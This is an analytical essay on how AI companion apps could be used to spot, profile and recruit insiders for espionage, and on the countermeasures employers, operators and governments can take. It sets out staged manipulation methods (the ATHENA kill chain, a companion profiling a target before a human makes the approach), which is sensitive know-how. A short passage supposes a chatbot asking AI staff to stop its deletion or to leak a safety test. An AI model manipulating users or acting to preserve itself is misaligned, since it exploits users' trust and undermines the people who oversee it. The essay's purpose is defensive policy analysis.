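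Guillory, Borsky and Guingrich come closer to making it with the ATHENA Kill Chain, a six-stage model of how an AI that people treat as human could lead a user from first contact to action. "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps an attacker must complete, any of which a defender might interrupt. In the Access stage, the companion becomes part of the user's routine. In Trust, it gains the user's confidence by remembering birthdays and giving good advice. In Hook, it provides a reward, such as affection, that makes the user want to stay. In Entice/Enrage, it intensifies what the user loves or hates. In Normalize, it changes what the user considers reasonable or right. The last stage, Actions, covers anything from a purchase to a data leak.

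ATHENA is an untested proposal, and the real cases its creators list don't clearly follow its sequence. Jaswant Singh Chail, for instance, had his plan and his crossbow before he had a companion, so his intention to act came before the Access stage. Rose Guingrich, one of ATHENA's three creators, also ran the trial in which using Replika for three weeks had no significant overall effect on people's social lives.

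The model lacks steps that espionage needs at the start and the end. It starts with whoever happens to be using the companion, but a spy has to find someone with access. It also stops at the first action, though a spy usually wants many more.

### Finding and assessing the target

A case officer starts with a target organisation and looks for people who work there. An AI posing as a human can do this faster, by searching professional profiles and forums and writing to anyone who looks promising. But whoever controls a companion has to wait for the right person to start using it, which is a serious handicap for an attacker who wants to get into one particular organisation.

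The companion does much better at assessment. The software in SCSP's story has to infer a researcher's frustration from anonymous posts and travel records, while a companion's controller could read the complaint in the researcher's own words. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of Americans who had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, including people who only wanted to be entertained. Of these users, 26% had talked to AI about problems in their work relationships, and 39% had told it things they would not tell other people. Only 31% had a lot of trust that the conversations were private, so some must have confided in it without that much trust.

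What people type isn't always a good guide to what they would do. Someone who rages about a manager one night may be content the next day, and 17% of the users in the survey had used AI to role-play. The user may also be setting a trap. Mulligan writes that most people who walk into an American intelligence station offering help are deranged, lying, planted by the other side or otherwise useless. A counterintelligence officer could just as easily pose as a bitter administrator on a suspect app. A case officer who meets the target can look for signs of a trap, but the companion's controller has little except text to judge by.

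### Building the relationship

A human case officer has to travel, pay for dinners and risk surveillance at every meeting, and Mulligan expects cameras, drones and AI to make that surveillance much harder to escape. An AI posing as a human avoids the travel but must keep the target believing it is human. The target will eventually suggest a video call or a weekend together. SCSP thinks live deepfake video could get the AI through the call, but it would not help when the target wants to meet in person.

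Ruth knows that the companion is software, so it needs no excuse for never meeting her or for answering at three in the morning, and she can't catch it pretending to be human. The only deception is about who controls it, and nothing in an ordinary conversation would prompt her to ask.

Mulligan gives a reason to think that all remote persuasion will get harder. He imagines that Diane receives a message bearing on whether some claim is true. The message's force comes partly from its connection with the truth and partly from pure persuasion, but Diane can't tell how much comes from each. As senders get better at tailoring messages to her, her finding a message convincing becomes weaker evidence that it is right. She should therefore change her mind less in response, and Mulligan concludes that it may become rational to put less trust in anything that doesn't reach her in person.

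This argument is about what Diane ought to do, but people often don't do what they ought to. David Slater sent military secrets to someone he knew only through messages, and in the shopping experiment most people chose the sponsored product even after a warning. Mulligan accepts that AI already rivals humans at persuasion in "specific, bounded settings". He wants case officers to keep meeting targets themselves, but to consult a model first about which topics to avoid, which objections to expect and what to wear.

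A companion also has little to give. Tai Shen Kuo paid for Gregg Bergersen's trips to Las Vegas and held out the prospect of a business partnership, while a companion can mostly offer attention, which its user already gets.

### Making the request

A companion known to be a machine is least effective when it has to ask for something. A case officer can promise money, protection or a new life abroad, and the target can judge whether he seems able to deliver. An AI posing as a human can make the same promises for as long as the target believes it is a person. But Ruth knows that her companion has no use for the design of a naval radar. If it asked for one, she would wonder who wanted it, and she might realise that somebody had been reading her conversations. She would also have the request in writing, whereas the Stasi's Romeos asked in person.

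The attacker could try to get around the problem in three ways, none of them very good. The companion could say that a journalist or a peace group needed the material, but Ruth would have to believe that. It could ask for something on its own behalf, as Blake Lemoine says LaMDA did when it asked for a lawyer, though few secrets would plausibly be useful to a chatbot. Or it could feed her resentment until she thought of leaking something herself, but then the attacker could not choose what she leaked, and she might give it to a newspaper.

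Even SCSP is sceptical about this stage. It describes persuading someone to betray their country as a process "that an algorithm cannot perform", and quotes Richard Moore, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, who called the bond between people who confide in each other "uniquely stubbornly human". These are assertions from a profession with an interest in their being true. They are also hard to reconcile with SCSP's claim that AI could deliver recruitment pitches tailored to a target's grievances. SCSP recommends that a human officer approve every recruitment, but its reason is accountability, so the recommendation isn't evidence that the software would fail.

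### Keeping the source

After recruitment, a source needs instructions, payment and a safe way to deliver material. SCSP thinks AI could help by giving security advice at any hour, watching for signs of stress and adjusting payments in digital currency. A companion could also reassure a frightened source every evening. But the conversations would leave a record that investigators might obtain, and a routine software update could change the companion's character at a critical moment. SCSP itself notes that people who risk their lives may badly need human contact.

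The attacker would also have to check what the source supplied. Mulligan warns that sources can now use language models to invent plausible secrets, with convincing documents to support them, and keep collecting their pay. An attacker who handled a source only through an app would find this hard to detect.

Mulligan's larger claim is that AI will make human sources and the officers who run them more valuable. He gives three reasons:

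- AI will make technical spying cheap for everyone, so the advantage will come from what it can't reach, such as a leader's intentions or a computer with no network connection. He compares this to betting on horses, where statistical models stopped giving gamblers an edge once every serious gambler had one.
- AI will flood electronic channels with fakes. If a government generates ten false phone calls for every real one, an eavesdropper may need a person inside to say which are real.
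- AI may make electronic messages easier to forge or intercept, which would bring back old methods such as leaving a package at an agreed hiding place.

The third reason counts directly against using a companion to handle a source. The other two are less reassuring for Ruth's employer, because if human sources become more valuable, hostile services will want more of them and have more use for anything that helps find people who might agree to become sources. Mulligan doesn't discuss companions, and he says his article concerns what intelligence services ought to do and makes few claims about what they are doing.

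### How many recruits, and how many refusals

A rough calculation shows what one compromised companion might achieve across a country. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) puts the number of people with access to American classified information at 2,949,756 on October 1, 2019. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) gives a newer count of about 5.4 million for the "national security population" in October 2022, but this includes people who were merely eligible for access or for a sensitive job. The older figure is the better starting point because it covers only people who had access.

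Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship. If people with security clearances do so at the same rate, about 118,000 of them use one. The remaining figures are guesses. Suppose one in twenty of them uses the companion the attacker controls, which leaves 5,900, and 5% of those are strongly attached to it, which leaves 295. If the attacker asks all 295 for secrets and 1% agree, the attacker gains about three spies.

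Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | People asked | Recruits | Refusals per recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 295 | 3 | 99 |
| Only the 1.38 million people eligible for Top Secret | 138 | 1.4 | 99 |
| 27% use companions, not 4% | 1,991 | 20 | 99 |
| Half of companion users use the attacker's product | 2,950 | 29 | 99 |
| 24% are strongly attached | 1,416 | 14 | 99 |
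| 1% are strongly attached | 59 | 0.6 | 99 |
| 10% of those asked agree | 295 | 29 | 9 |
| 0.1% of those asked agree | 295 | 0.3 | 999 |

The 27% is the Imagining the Digital Future Center's figure for adult internet users, using its much broader definition. The 24% is the share of those users who would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot". People with clearances may differ from the average in either direction. Most are of working age, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that younger adults turn to chatbots for support more than older adults do. But some will have thought harder than most people about who might read their messages.

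The attacker would gain about 9,600 spies if the rates of use, reach, attachment and agreement were all at their highest, and 0.06 if they were all at their lowest. These results differ by a factor of more than 160,000, so the calculation is not usable as a forecast. Even three recruits would be a lot, though, since Herbig's study, which covers nearly seven decades, found only 57 exposed American spies whom foreign intelligence services had recruited.

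The last column is more informative. A more popular app or more devoted users would increase recruits and refusals in the same proportion. Only the rate of agreement changes the ratio of refusals to recruits. If a share *c* of those asked agree, the attacker can expect (1 − *c*)/*c* refusals for each recruit, which is 99 when *c* is 1%.

Anyone who refuses might report the request. Suppose the attacker asks people one at a time, a share *c* agree, and a share *r* of those who refuse report it. The chance of gaining a recruit before anyone makes a report is *c*/(*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*). If 1% agree and one in ten of the others report the request, that chance is about 9%. The attacker would have an even chance if targets were about as likely to agree as to report.

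A single report would also do more damage to an operation that uses a companion than to one run by case officers. An officer who is reported may lose his cover and have to leave the country, but his colleagues can carry on with other targets. One companion can cultivate hundreds of people, but because everyone in the example uses the same one, a single screenshot could lead investigators to the company that runs it, and from there to every other target.

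A sensible attacker would approach only the most promising of the 295, using their conversations to identify who was in debt, furious or in despair. If the attacker asked 20 such people and 10% agreed, there would be two recruits and 18 refusals, and the chance of success before the first report would rise to slightly better than even. Case officers also lead up to a serious request with harmless ones, and someone who turns down a harmless request may have nothing to report. These tactics make the scheme less reckless, but they depend on the attacker being able to tell from people's messages who is willing. No study has tested whether anyone can do that.

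### Cheaper ways to get an insider

Most known spies acted for money, out of divided loyalties or from a grievance, and few did so mainly to please someone. This is a strong objection to the idea that a companion could recruit a user through romantic affection, its particular strength, but a weak objection to using one to find people who might sell secrets. A person with debts or a grudge may tell a companion about them long before approaching an embassy, and a controller reading the conversations could send somebody with an offer.

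The harder objection to answer is that building a popular companion and waiting for the right people to become attached to it would be slow and expensive compared with methods states already use. SCSP describes Chinese operatives creating fake LinkedIn profiles on an industrial scale, and Iranian agents posing as job recruiters in Haifa and Jerusalem to enlist Israelis. A false recruiter can choose whom to contact, has an innocent reason to ask about someone's work, and can offer money from the start. North Korea often doesn't need to recruit anyone. According to SCSP, thousands of its IT workers have taken jobs abroad or online under false identities, which potentially makes them insiders themselves.

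The comparison changes if the attacker doesn't have to build a companion. A government that can compel an existing operator to hand over conversations, or can download a stolen database, would pay for little more than searching the data. Many cleared employees have also heard warnings about strangers with generous job offers, but probably few have heard similar warnings about companions. An intelligence service would therefore have good reason to read companion conversations it obtained, but much less reason to launch its own companion.

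### A companion that prepares and a person who asks

The companion is good at assessing a target but bad at making the request, so an attacker might use it for the assessment and have a person make the request. Romance scammers already divide these two tasks. In SCSP's story, an AI system talks to the researcher under a false persona for about a week, until he offers a secure way to stay in touch. A case officer then takes over, with the full conversation and an analysis of the researcher's mood, and meets him while posing as a corporate recruiter.

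In Ruth's case, the controller would learn from her conversations that the team leader's job had gone to a man she had trained. Some weeks later, a recruiter might call about a senior post at another firm and, after a few friendly meetings, offer to pay for information about her current employer. Ruth would not wonder why a machine wanted documents, because a person would be asking for them. If she refused and reported the recruiter, nothing would obviously connect him to the companion, so the other targets would remain undiscovered. She might also tell the companion about the offer, which would warn the controller that she was suspicious.

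The weakness is that Ruth's affection would not transfer to the recruiter. She is attached to the companion and has never heard of him, so he would have to earn her trust from the beginning. He would gain mainly knowledge about her, and even that may not help him much in conversation, because personal details added very little to AI's persuasiveness in the large political experiments. The knowledge would be most useful earlier, in choosing Ruth over her 5,000 colleagues.

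The companion could also encourage her to take the call, as a friend might. That might transfer some of her trust in the companion to the recruiter, but no experiment has tested this, and it would require control over what the companion writes. Without that encouragement, the scheme requires only a user who talks about work and an outsider who can read the conversation. The user doesn't have to be attached to the companion or do what it says. This makes the scheme the most plausible route from a companion to a recruited insider, though there is still no publicly known case of it.

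### Who would be worth the effort

The method suits targets who are valuable enough to justify individual attention from a human officer. Systems administrators are obvious candidates, because one administrator may be able to open thousands of other people's files. In 2026 the staff of AI companies also attracted a great deal of attention from spies and the people who try to catch them.

*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

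AI companies have responded by hiring more counterintelligence staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025, and that OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. Some of the recruits are former spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired from American intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and that foreign states or competitors might put pressure on employees after they joined. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026)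 reports that counterintelligence training at firms such as OpenAI now covers honey traps.

All the reported approaches came from people. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says an approach may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. By the time a security officer objects, he says, the target may already be too emotionally invested to listen. Someone attached to a companion might react the same way, but nobody has reported such a case at an AI company.

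Mulligan gives another reason AI researchers might be open to recruitment. He tells American case officers that many potential sources in the field are conflicted about their work because they are unsure how AI will develop and what dangers it may pose. An appeal to help the West beat China will persuade some of them. Others consider that contest trivial compared with the risk that AI destroys humanity, and Mulligan suggests telling them that no other country can be relied on to build AI safely. A rival intelligence service could make the same argument for its own country, or claim to represent a safety campaign.

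A companion might be unusually well placed to hear these doubts. An engineer who thinks the next model is dangerous may not want to tell a manager, or friends whose shares depend on its release, but might well tell a chatbot. AI staff may also be the only group a machine could plausibly ask for something, because their secrets concern machines. A request to publish a hidden safety test, or to stop the company from deleting an old model, would make some sense coming from a chatbot. Lemoine's case suggests that people who work with language models and know how they work can still take such a request seriously.

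But these people are few. On the starting assumptions above, an AI company with 5,000 employees would have ten who used the attacker's companion, of whom an average of 0.5 would be strongly attached to it. An attacker targeting that company would need control of a chatbot its staff already used heavily. For many of them, that is presumably their employer's own chatbot, which the company's security team guards and some of their colleagues know how to inspect.

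## What companies, employers and governments can do

No single organisation controls every step from an employee's loneliness to the theft of a secret. A companion's operator decides how it talks and what it stores, governments can set rules for operators, and Ruth's employer can limit what she can give away. Lawmakers have concentrated on attachment, mostly out of concern about children and suicide. Employers have the most power over the last step, recruitment, where their measures can work whichever companion Ruth uses.

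### Reducing attachment

An operator can change a companion's instructions or training so that it encourages a relationship less. A small change may not help, because people in Kirk's trial became most attached to a moderately warm model. A large change would drive customers away, as OpenAI found when users demanded GPT-4o back. It would also leave much of the reliance in place, because people came to rely on even a fairly impersonal model when they discussed their feelings with it.

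Employers can offer staff with clearances a counsellor who also holds one. This might help if staff turn to AI companions because they can't discuss the strain of their work at home, as Campbell suggested in Scientific American. The salary would be a modest cost, but staff would use the service only if they trusted the counsellor not to repeat everything to the security office. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce the use of companions.

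Some laws require reminders that the user is talking to a machine. New York requires one at the start of a conversation and every three hours thereafter. China requires a pop-up when a user seems dependent, and a note about time spent after every two hours of continuous use. The evidence that reminders work is poor. Campbell observed that users grew attached to companions despite regular pop-up disclaimers, and everyone in Kirk's trial knew that they were talking to AI. In the shopping experiment, labels and a warning changed people's choices only slightly.

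Most users of AI companions already know they are talking to software, so a reminder of this corrects no false belief. An employee may have forgotten that the companion's operator can read what she types, so a notice saying "our staff can see this conversation" would probably do more for her employer's security. Operators have little reason to display one.

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional attachment to AI. Five government agencies issued its Interim Measures in April 2026, and they took effect on July 15. The measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer the Chinese public continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work assistants and similar tools that don't offer such interaction. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa, operators may not flatter users so much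 that they become dependent or neglect real relationships, and may not make replacing human companionship a goal of the service. They also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

The largest companies responded by removing features. Tencent took custom companions out of its Yuanbao assistant on June 30, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced in early July that they would do the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Qwen's users lost their old conversations. Doubao's users had until October 15 to move their data to Maoxiang, a companion app that ByteDance also owns, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that some people had modelled their characters on dead relatives and mourned them again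 online.

All three companies kept their general assistants, so anyone who wants to confide in Doubao still can. But operators of other chatbot apps told Sixth Tone that many users were arriving from Doubao and Qwen, and they began checking users' identity documents. This is worse for security, because small apps have had the worst leaks and an identity check ties an intimate conversation to a legal name. The thief who stole Muah.AI's data had only email addresses to identify users.

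### Limiting what a companion keeps

Guillory and colleagues recommend that companies cap a companion's long-term memory by default. If an operator deletes conversations after 30 days, a thief gets a month of Ruth's remarks instead of several years' worth. A cap might hurt operators less than they fear, because access to earlier conversations made little difference to most measures of attachment in Kirk's trial. But that trial lasted only a month, and Stanciuc describes Chinese users protesting about the loss of much longer histories.

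Deleting conversations does not protect them from someone who reads messages as they arrive, and a court can order a company to keep them. In 2025 an American judge made OpenAI keep conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case.

Ordinary encryption protects text on its way to the operator and on the operator's disks, but the model needs readable text, so the operator has to be able to unlock it. An operator can avoid this by running the model on the user's own phone and never receiving the conversation. The small models in the King's College experiment could already run on some phones. However, the user gets a weaker model, and the operator can't notice a suicidal message or earn money from what people write. Another option is a sealed server, whose hardware stops even the operator's staff from looking inside. Apple has used such servers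 for some of its AI features since 2024. Sealed servers need special equipment, and the user still has to trust whoever designed them. Nobody can steal a transcript from an operator that never had it, so the case for both methods is strong, though it rests more on engineering than on experiments.

China's rules protect the privacy of users' conversations but also push operators to monitor them. Operators must encrypt conversations, restrict who can see them, and let users copy or delete their history. They also need separate consent before they train a model on sensitive personal information. The draft required that consent for all conversations, and Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, correctly guessed that officials would soften the requirement. But operators must detect distress, dependence and impending financial loss,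 which is very hard to do without software that reads every conversation. California and New York create a milder version of the same conflict by requiring operators to respond to suicidal messages.

One Chinese provision deals directly with elicitation. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that operators may not generate content that "induces or solicits the disclosure of state secrets". The ban also covers work secrets, trade secrets and personal information, but it would be difficult to enforce. If a companion asked Ruth whether she was still alone on the late shift, the question would sound kind, and an inspector would need to know her job to see the problem. The fines are also small, at about $1,500 to $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and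 Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), though officials can also order an operator to suspend the service.

### Restricting manipulation

Some manipulation is easy to check for. China's rules forbid a companion to keep talking when the user asks to leave. An inspector could test compliance in an afternoon by saying goodbye to each app 200 times, as De Freitas and his co-authors did. Laws in Oregon and Washington, which take effect on January 1, 2027, restrict messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors.

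The European Union's AI Act applies to people of any age. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm to that person or to others. The ban would plausibly cover a companion that tricked Ruth into a crime. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which could ruin a commercial operator but would hardly deter a foreign intelligence service. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not restrain Europe's own intelligence services.

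A companion that told Ruth only true things about civilians killed by her firm's customer might not break any ban on manipulation. Automated filters are unlikely to catch it, given that they missed almost all the romance-scam dialogue in Gressel's test. A better filter would have to follow a conversation for weeks and detect that it kept returning to someone's employer. That would require storing and analysing text that a cautious operator would delete, and an operator working for a hostile service would switch the filter off.

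In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of their companions, especially for children. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security. Congress has also focused mainly on children. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bipartisan bill in 2025 to protect them from "predatory AI chatbots", and FDD noted in July 2026 that recent proposals, including a child safety bill with Senate backing, had focused on minors.

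| Law or action | What it mainly addresses | Whether it addresses espionage |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Dependence at any age, minors, users in crisis | Partly: bans soliciting state, work and trade secrets |
| California's SB 243 | Telling users it is AI, suicide, minors | No |
| New York's companion law | Telling users it is AI, suicide | No |
| Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 | Suicide, sexual exploitation, manipulation of minors | No |
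| FTC inquiry | Effects on children and teenagers | No |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Manipulation that causes significant harm, at any age | Only indirectly, and with a national security exemption |
| Bills in Congress | Minors | No |

A law that doesn't mention espionage can still help. A companion that lets users leave and discloses that it is software is slightly less useful to anyone who might misuse it, including spies. But SB 243 requires break reminders only for users the operator knows are minors, which excludes nearly everyone with a security clearance.

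### Keeping hostile parties out

FDD argues that China already treats companions as a national security risk and that Washington should too. The Chinese rules only partly support the first claim. Article 1 lists national security as a purpose, the Ministry of Public Security is one of the five issuing agencies, and operators must carry out an assessment if a service may endanger national security.

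However, much of this wording is standard. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, open with almost the same phrase about preserving national security. The "security assessments" that FDD cites are "safety assessments" in Latham & Watkins' summary, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. The assessments' required topics include training data, users in crisis, the protection of minors and the elderly, and complaints, but not foreign intelligence.

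Chinese accounts of the rules also focus on harm to users. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) presented the rules as a way to curb emotional dependency. The Hunan Provincial Government titled its report *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026). In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the researcher Xin Yanyan lists the dangers as leaks of private information, manipulation, addiction and extreme emotions, and does not mention spies. Singer and Sheehan trace the draft to worries about addiction and self-harm, and found that Chinese policy discussions often cited the American lawsuit over a Character.AI user's death.

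Public evidence suggests that Beijing regards companions chiefly as a threat to users' mental health and social lives, though it may have unpublished motives. It added a ban on soliciting secrets, but the rules don't restrict the state's own access to conversations. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, operators may not give conversations to third parties without consent "unless otherwise provided by law", an exception that covers the National Intelligence Law.

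SCSP, Usher's think tank, has made the most specific American proposals. The proposals, summarised in NewsUSA's *What AI Companions Mean for National Security*, are to ban companions from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, make app stores label where companions were developed, publicise the risks, and explore using companions to gather foreign intelligence.

A ban would protect against the danger SCSP worries about most, that a government could compel an operator to hand over conversations. It would also mostly affect people without security clearances, since very few of Talkie's millions of American users can have held one. Enforcing it could take years. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force the sale or removal of TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it the following January, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement.

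The larger objection is that a ban on foreign apps does not prevent breaches of domestic ones. A Chinese intelligence officer can download leaked American conversations from a criminal forum, whatever country the app came from. Banned users might also move to obscure apps with worse security, as some Chinese users may have done in July. A rule requiring every operator, foreign or domestic, to delete old conversations and fix known weaknesses would protect a country's insiders from breaches better than a ban would. A ban would still address a problem that this rule does not, which is that a foreign government can compel an operator to hand over conversations.

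Origin labels are cheaper, and would at least have answered Campbell's question about who had made her companion, Jed. But a label showing where programmers wrote an app may not show where its owner lives, where its servers are or who trained its model. Grindr would have carried the same label before and after its Chinese owner sold it. Ruth would learn more from a label that listed the current owner and the country where staff can read conversations.

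Public warnings cost almost nothing, and some already exist. In March 2026 the FBI warned through IC3, its internet crime centre, that China's security laws could give its government access to data from apps with infrastructure there. A month later the US Navy told sailors to beware of "dating or other apps" that encourage them to share personal information, according to Raw Story's *US troops warned against using dating apps amid 'psychological influence' campaign*. This wording is broad enough to include AI companions, but naming them would be an easy improvement, because a sailor who thinks of an app as a friend may not recognise it in the description.

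SCSP wants American intelligence to use companions, which is hard to reconcile with the other recommendations. If the US government did this, every other government would have a good reason to ban American companions, including ChatGPT, and the companies that make them would lose customers abroad even if they had no part in it.

FDD prefers a review of individual companies. It wants the Federal Trade Commission to share what it learns with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security through a process modelled on Team Telecom, the group of agencies that examines foreign investment in American telecommunications. A review could look at ownership and staff access, which a label would not show. But officials can investigate telecommunications companies when they apply for a licence, whereas anyone can publish a companion without one.

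### A candidate who loves a companion

Guillory and colleagues imagine someone who is openly in love with an AI companion applying for a high-level U.S. security clearance. They ask whether this is a counterintelligence threat but don't answer the question, and they urge agencies to prepare for such cases. Officials would judge the applicant under the adjudicative guidelines, a list of 13 areas of concern that the Director of National Intelligence issued in December 2016 and that took effect in June 2017.

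Mia is not a foreign contact in the ordinary sense. Guideline B covers contact with a person who is a citizen or resident of a foreign country, and Mia is software. For the same reason, the separate duty to report bonds of affection with foreign nationals doesn't apply. But Guideline B also addresses foreign interests that could manipulate or pressure someone. If a company in Shanghai runs Mia, an official could reasonably treat the company as the foreign contact. The case is much weaker if an American company runs Mia on a model trained in China, because the model's developer doesn't receive the conversations.

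Mia could still be a vulnerability. Guideline E covers conduct, or the concealment of it, that exposes a person to exploitation. Daniel's openness helps him a great deal, since nobody can threaten to reveal a relationship that his family and the investigators already know about. But a blackmailer could still use what he has told Mia, such as a friend's secret or a sexual fantasy. Guideline D, on sexual behaviour, allows officials to set aside conduct that is private, consensual and discreet, although it was presumably written with two people in mind.

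Officials need to take the most care with Guideline I, on psychological conditions. It doesn't require a diagnosis, so an official might be tempted to use it simply because the relationship seems bizarre. The test should be whether Daniel's judgement or reliability has suffered. Loving Mia is odd but harmless if he goes to work, pays his bills and knows what she is. There is real cause for concern if he believes that her interests outweigh his promises to an employer, as Blake Lemoine came to believe about LaMDA.

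So the relationship should count as a private matter unless the facts show otherwise. Investigators would need to know who runs Mia, whether Daniel has told her anything confidential about his present job, and what he would do if she asked for something or disappeared. They would not need to read the couple's romantic messages. If the agency still had concerns, the guidelines would let it grant the clearance with conditions, such as never discussing work with Mia and moving her to an operator the agency trusts. Moving her may be possible, because a companion's character and memory are mostly text, but only if the operator lets Daniel take that text. China's rules give users the right to copy their chat history, but few American users have an equally clear right.

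If officials refused him a clearance, other people in love with companions would hear about it and not mention their relationships at their own interviews. One refusal could therefore leave many hidden relationships for a blackmailer to find, even though it looks like the cautious choice under guidelines that tell officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

### Reporting, amnesty and limits on access

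An agency could require everyone with a security clearance to report using an AI companion, so that it would know whom to warn if an app leaked user data. But if Pew's figure of 4% applied to them, about 118,000 people would have to report, and most of the reports would be useless. The list would also be a valuable target for hackers. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people.

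The more serious problem is that employees required to disclose that they love a chatbot could be ashamed and hide it, which would leave them open to blackmail. The US government made a similar mistake on a larger scale when it denied security clearances to gay people for decades, partly on the theory that they could be blackmailed. The policy gave them a strong reason to hide their sexuality, and blackmailers could threaten to reveal it. A 1995 executive order ended denials based on sexual orientation alone.

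It makes more sense to require people to report events, such as a companion asking for protected information or a stranger quoting an old conversation with it, than to require them to report relationships. Americans with security clearances must already report attempts at elicitation or blackmail, by whatever means, but getting them to do it is difficult. If 1% of an attacker's targets agree to help and one in ten of the others report the request, the attacker has about a 9% chance of recruiting someone before the first report. That chance falls to about 2% if half of the others report the request, and rises to about 50% if shame reduces reporting to one in a hundred.

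Employers can encourage reports by promising not to punish the people who make them. After the Muah.AI breach, Linklaters advised companies to give staff a way to report extortion and to support those who use it, for example with identity monitoring. It doubted that many people in the leaked data would come forward, since some had asked for illegal images of children. An employer can offer amnesty for an affair, an embarrassing fantasy or the use of a forbidden app, but it cannot promise immunity from prosecution for requests like those.

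An employer's amnesty for people who report blackmail should probably also cover employees who have already complied once. Otherwise, someone who has handed over one password under threat will feel trapped, and the blackmailer will ask for a second. A guilty employee may invent a blackmailer when an investigation gets close, so the employer could limit the amnesty to people who report before anyone has discovered the act. No experiment shows how many more people would report under such a promise.

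The remaining measures are for when somebody gives in. Linklaters recommends repeated vetting where privacy law allows it, continual checks on people already inside the network, and strict control of administrators' powers. Under such controls, Ruth would have no permanent right to create accounts. She would request it for a particular task, the system would record what she did, and the right would expire.

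Two-person approval goes further, since nobody can add an account until a colleague agrees. The US National Security Agency announced a rule of this kind for its administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden copied a vast number of its files. If one administrator in 100 would betray the firm, and colleagues decided independently, only one pair in 10,000 would do so together. In practice colleagues influence each other, and Martin may approve Ruth's requests without reading them because he trusts her. A thief with recordings of her voice may also phone him, pose as her and ask for approval. The firm also needs a second person on the late shift, including during Martin's two-week holiday in March, and emergency repairs take longer.

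The rule is probably worth the money for a firm whose servers hold a naval radar design, because it works equally well against an AI companion, a lover or a bribe. But it protects systems much better than knowledge, and would not have stopped David Slater from typing out what he had learned in a briefing.
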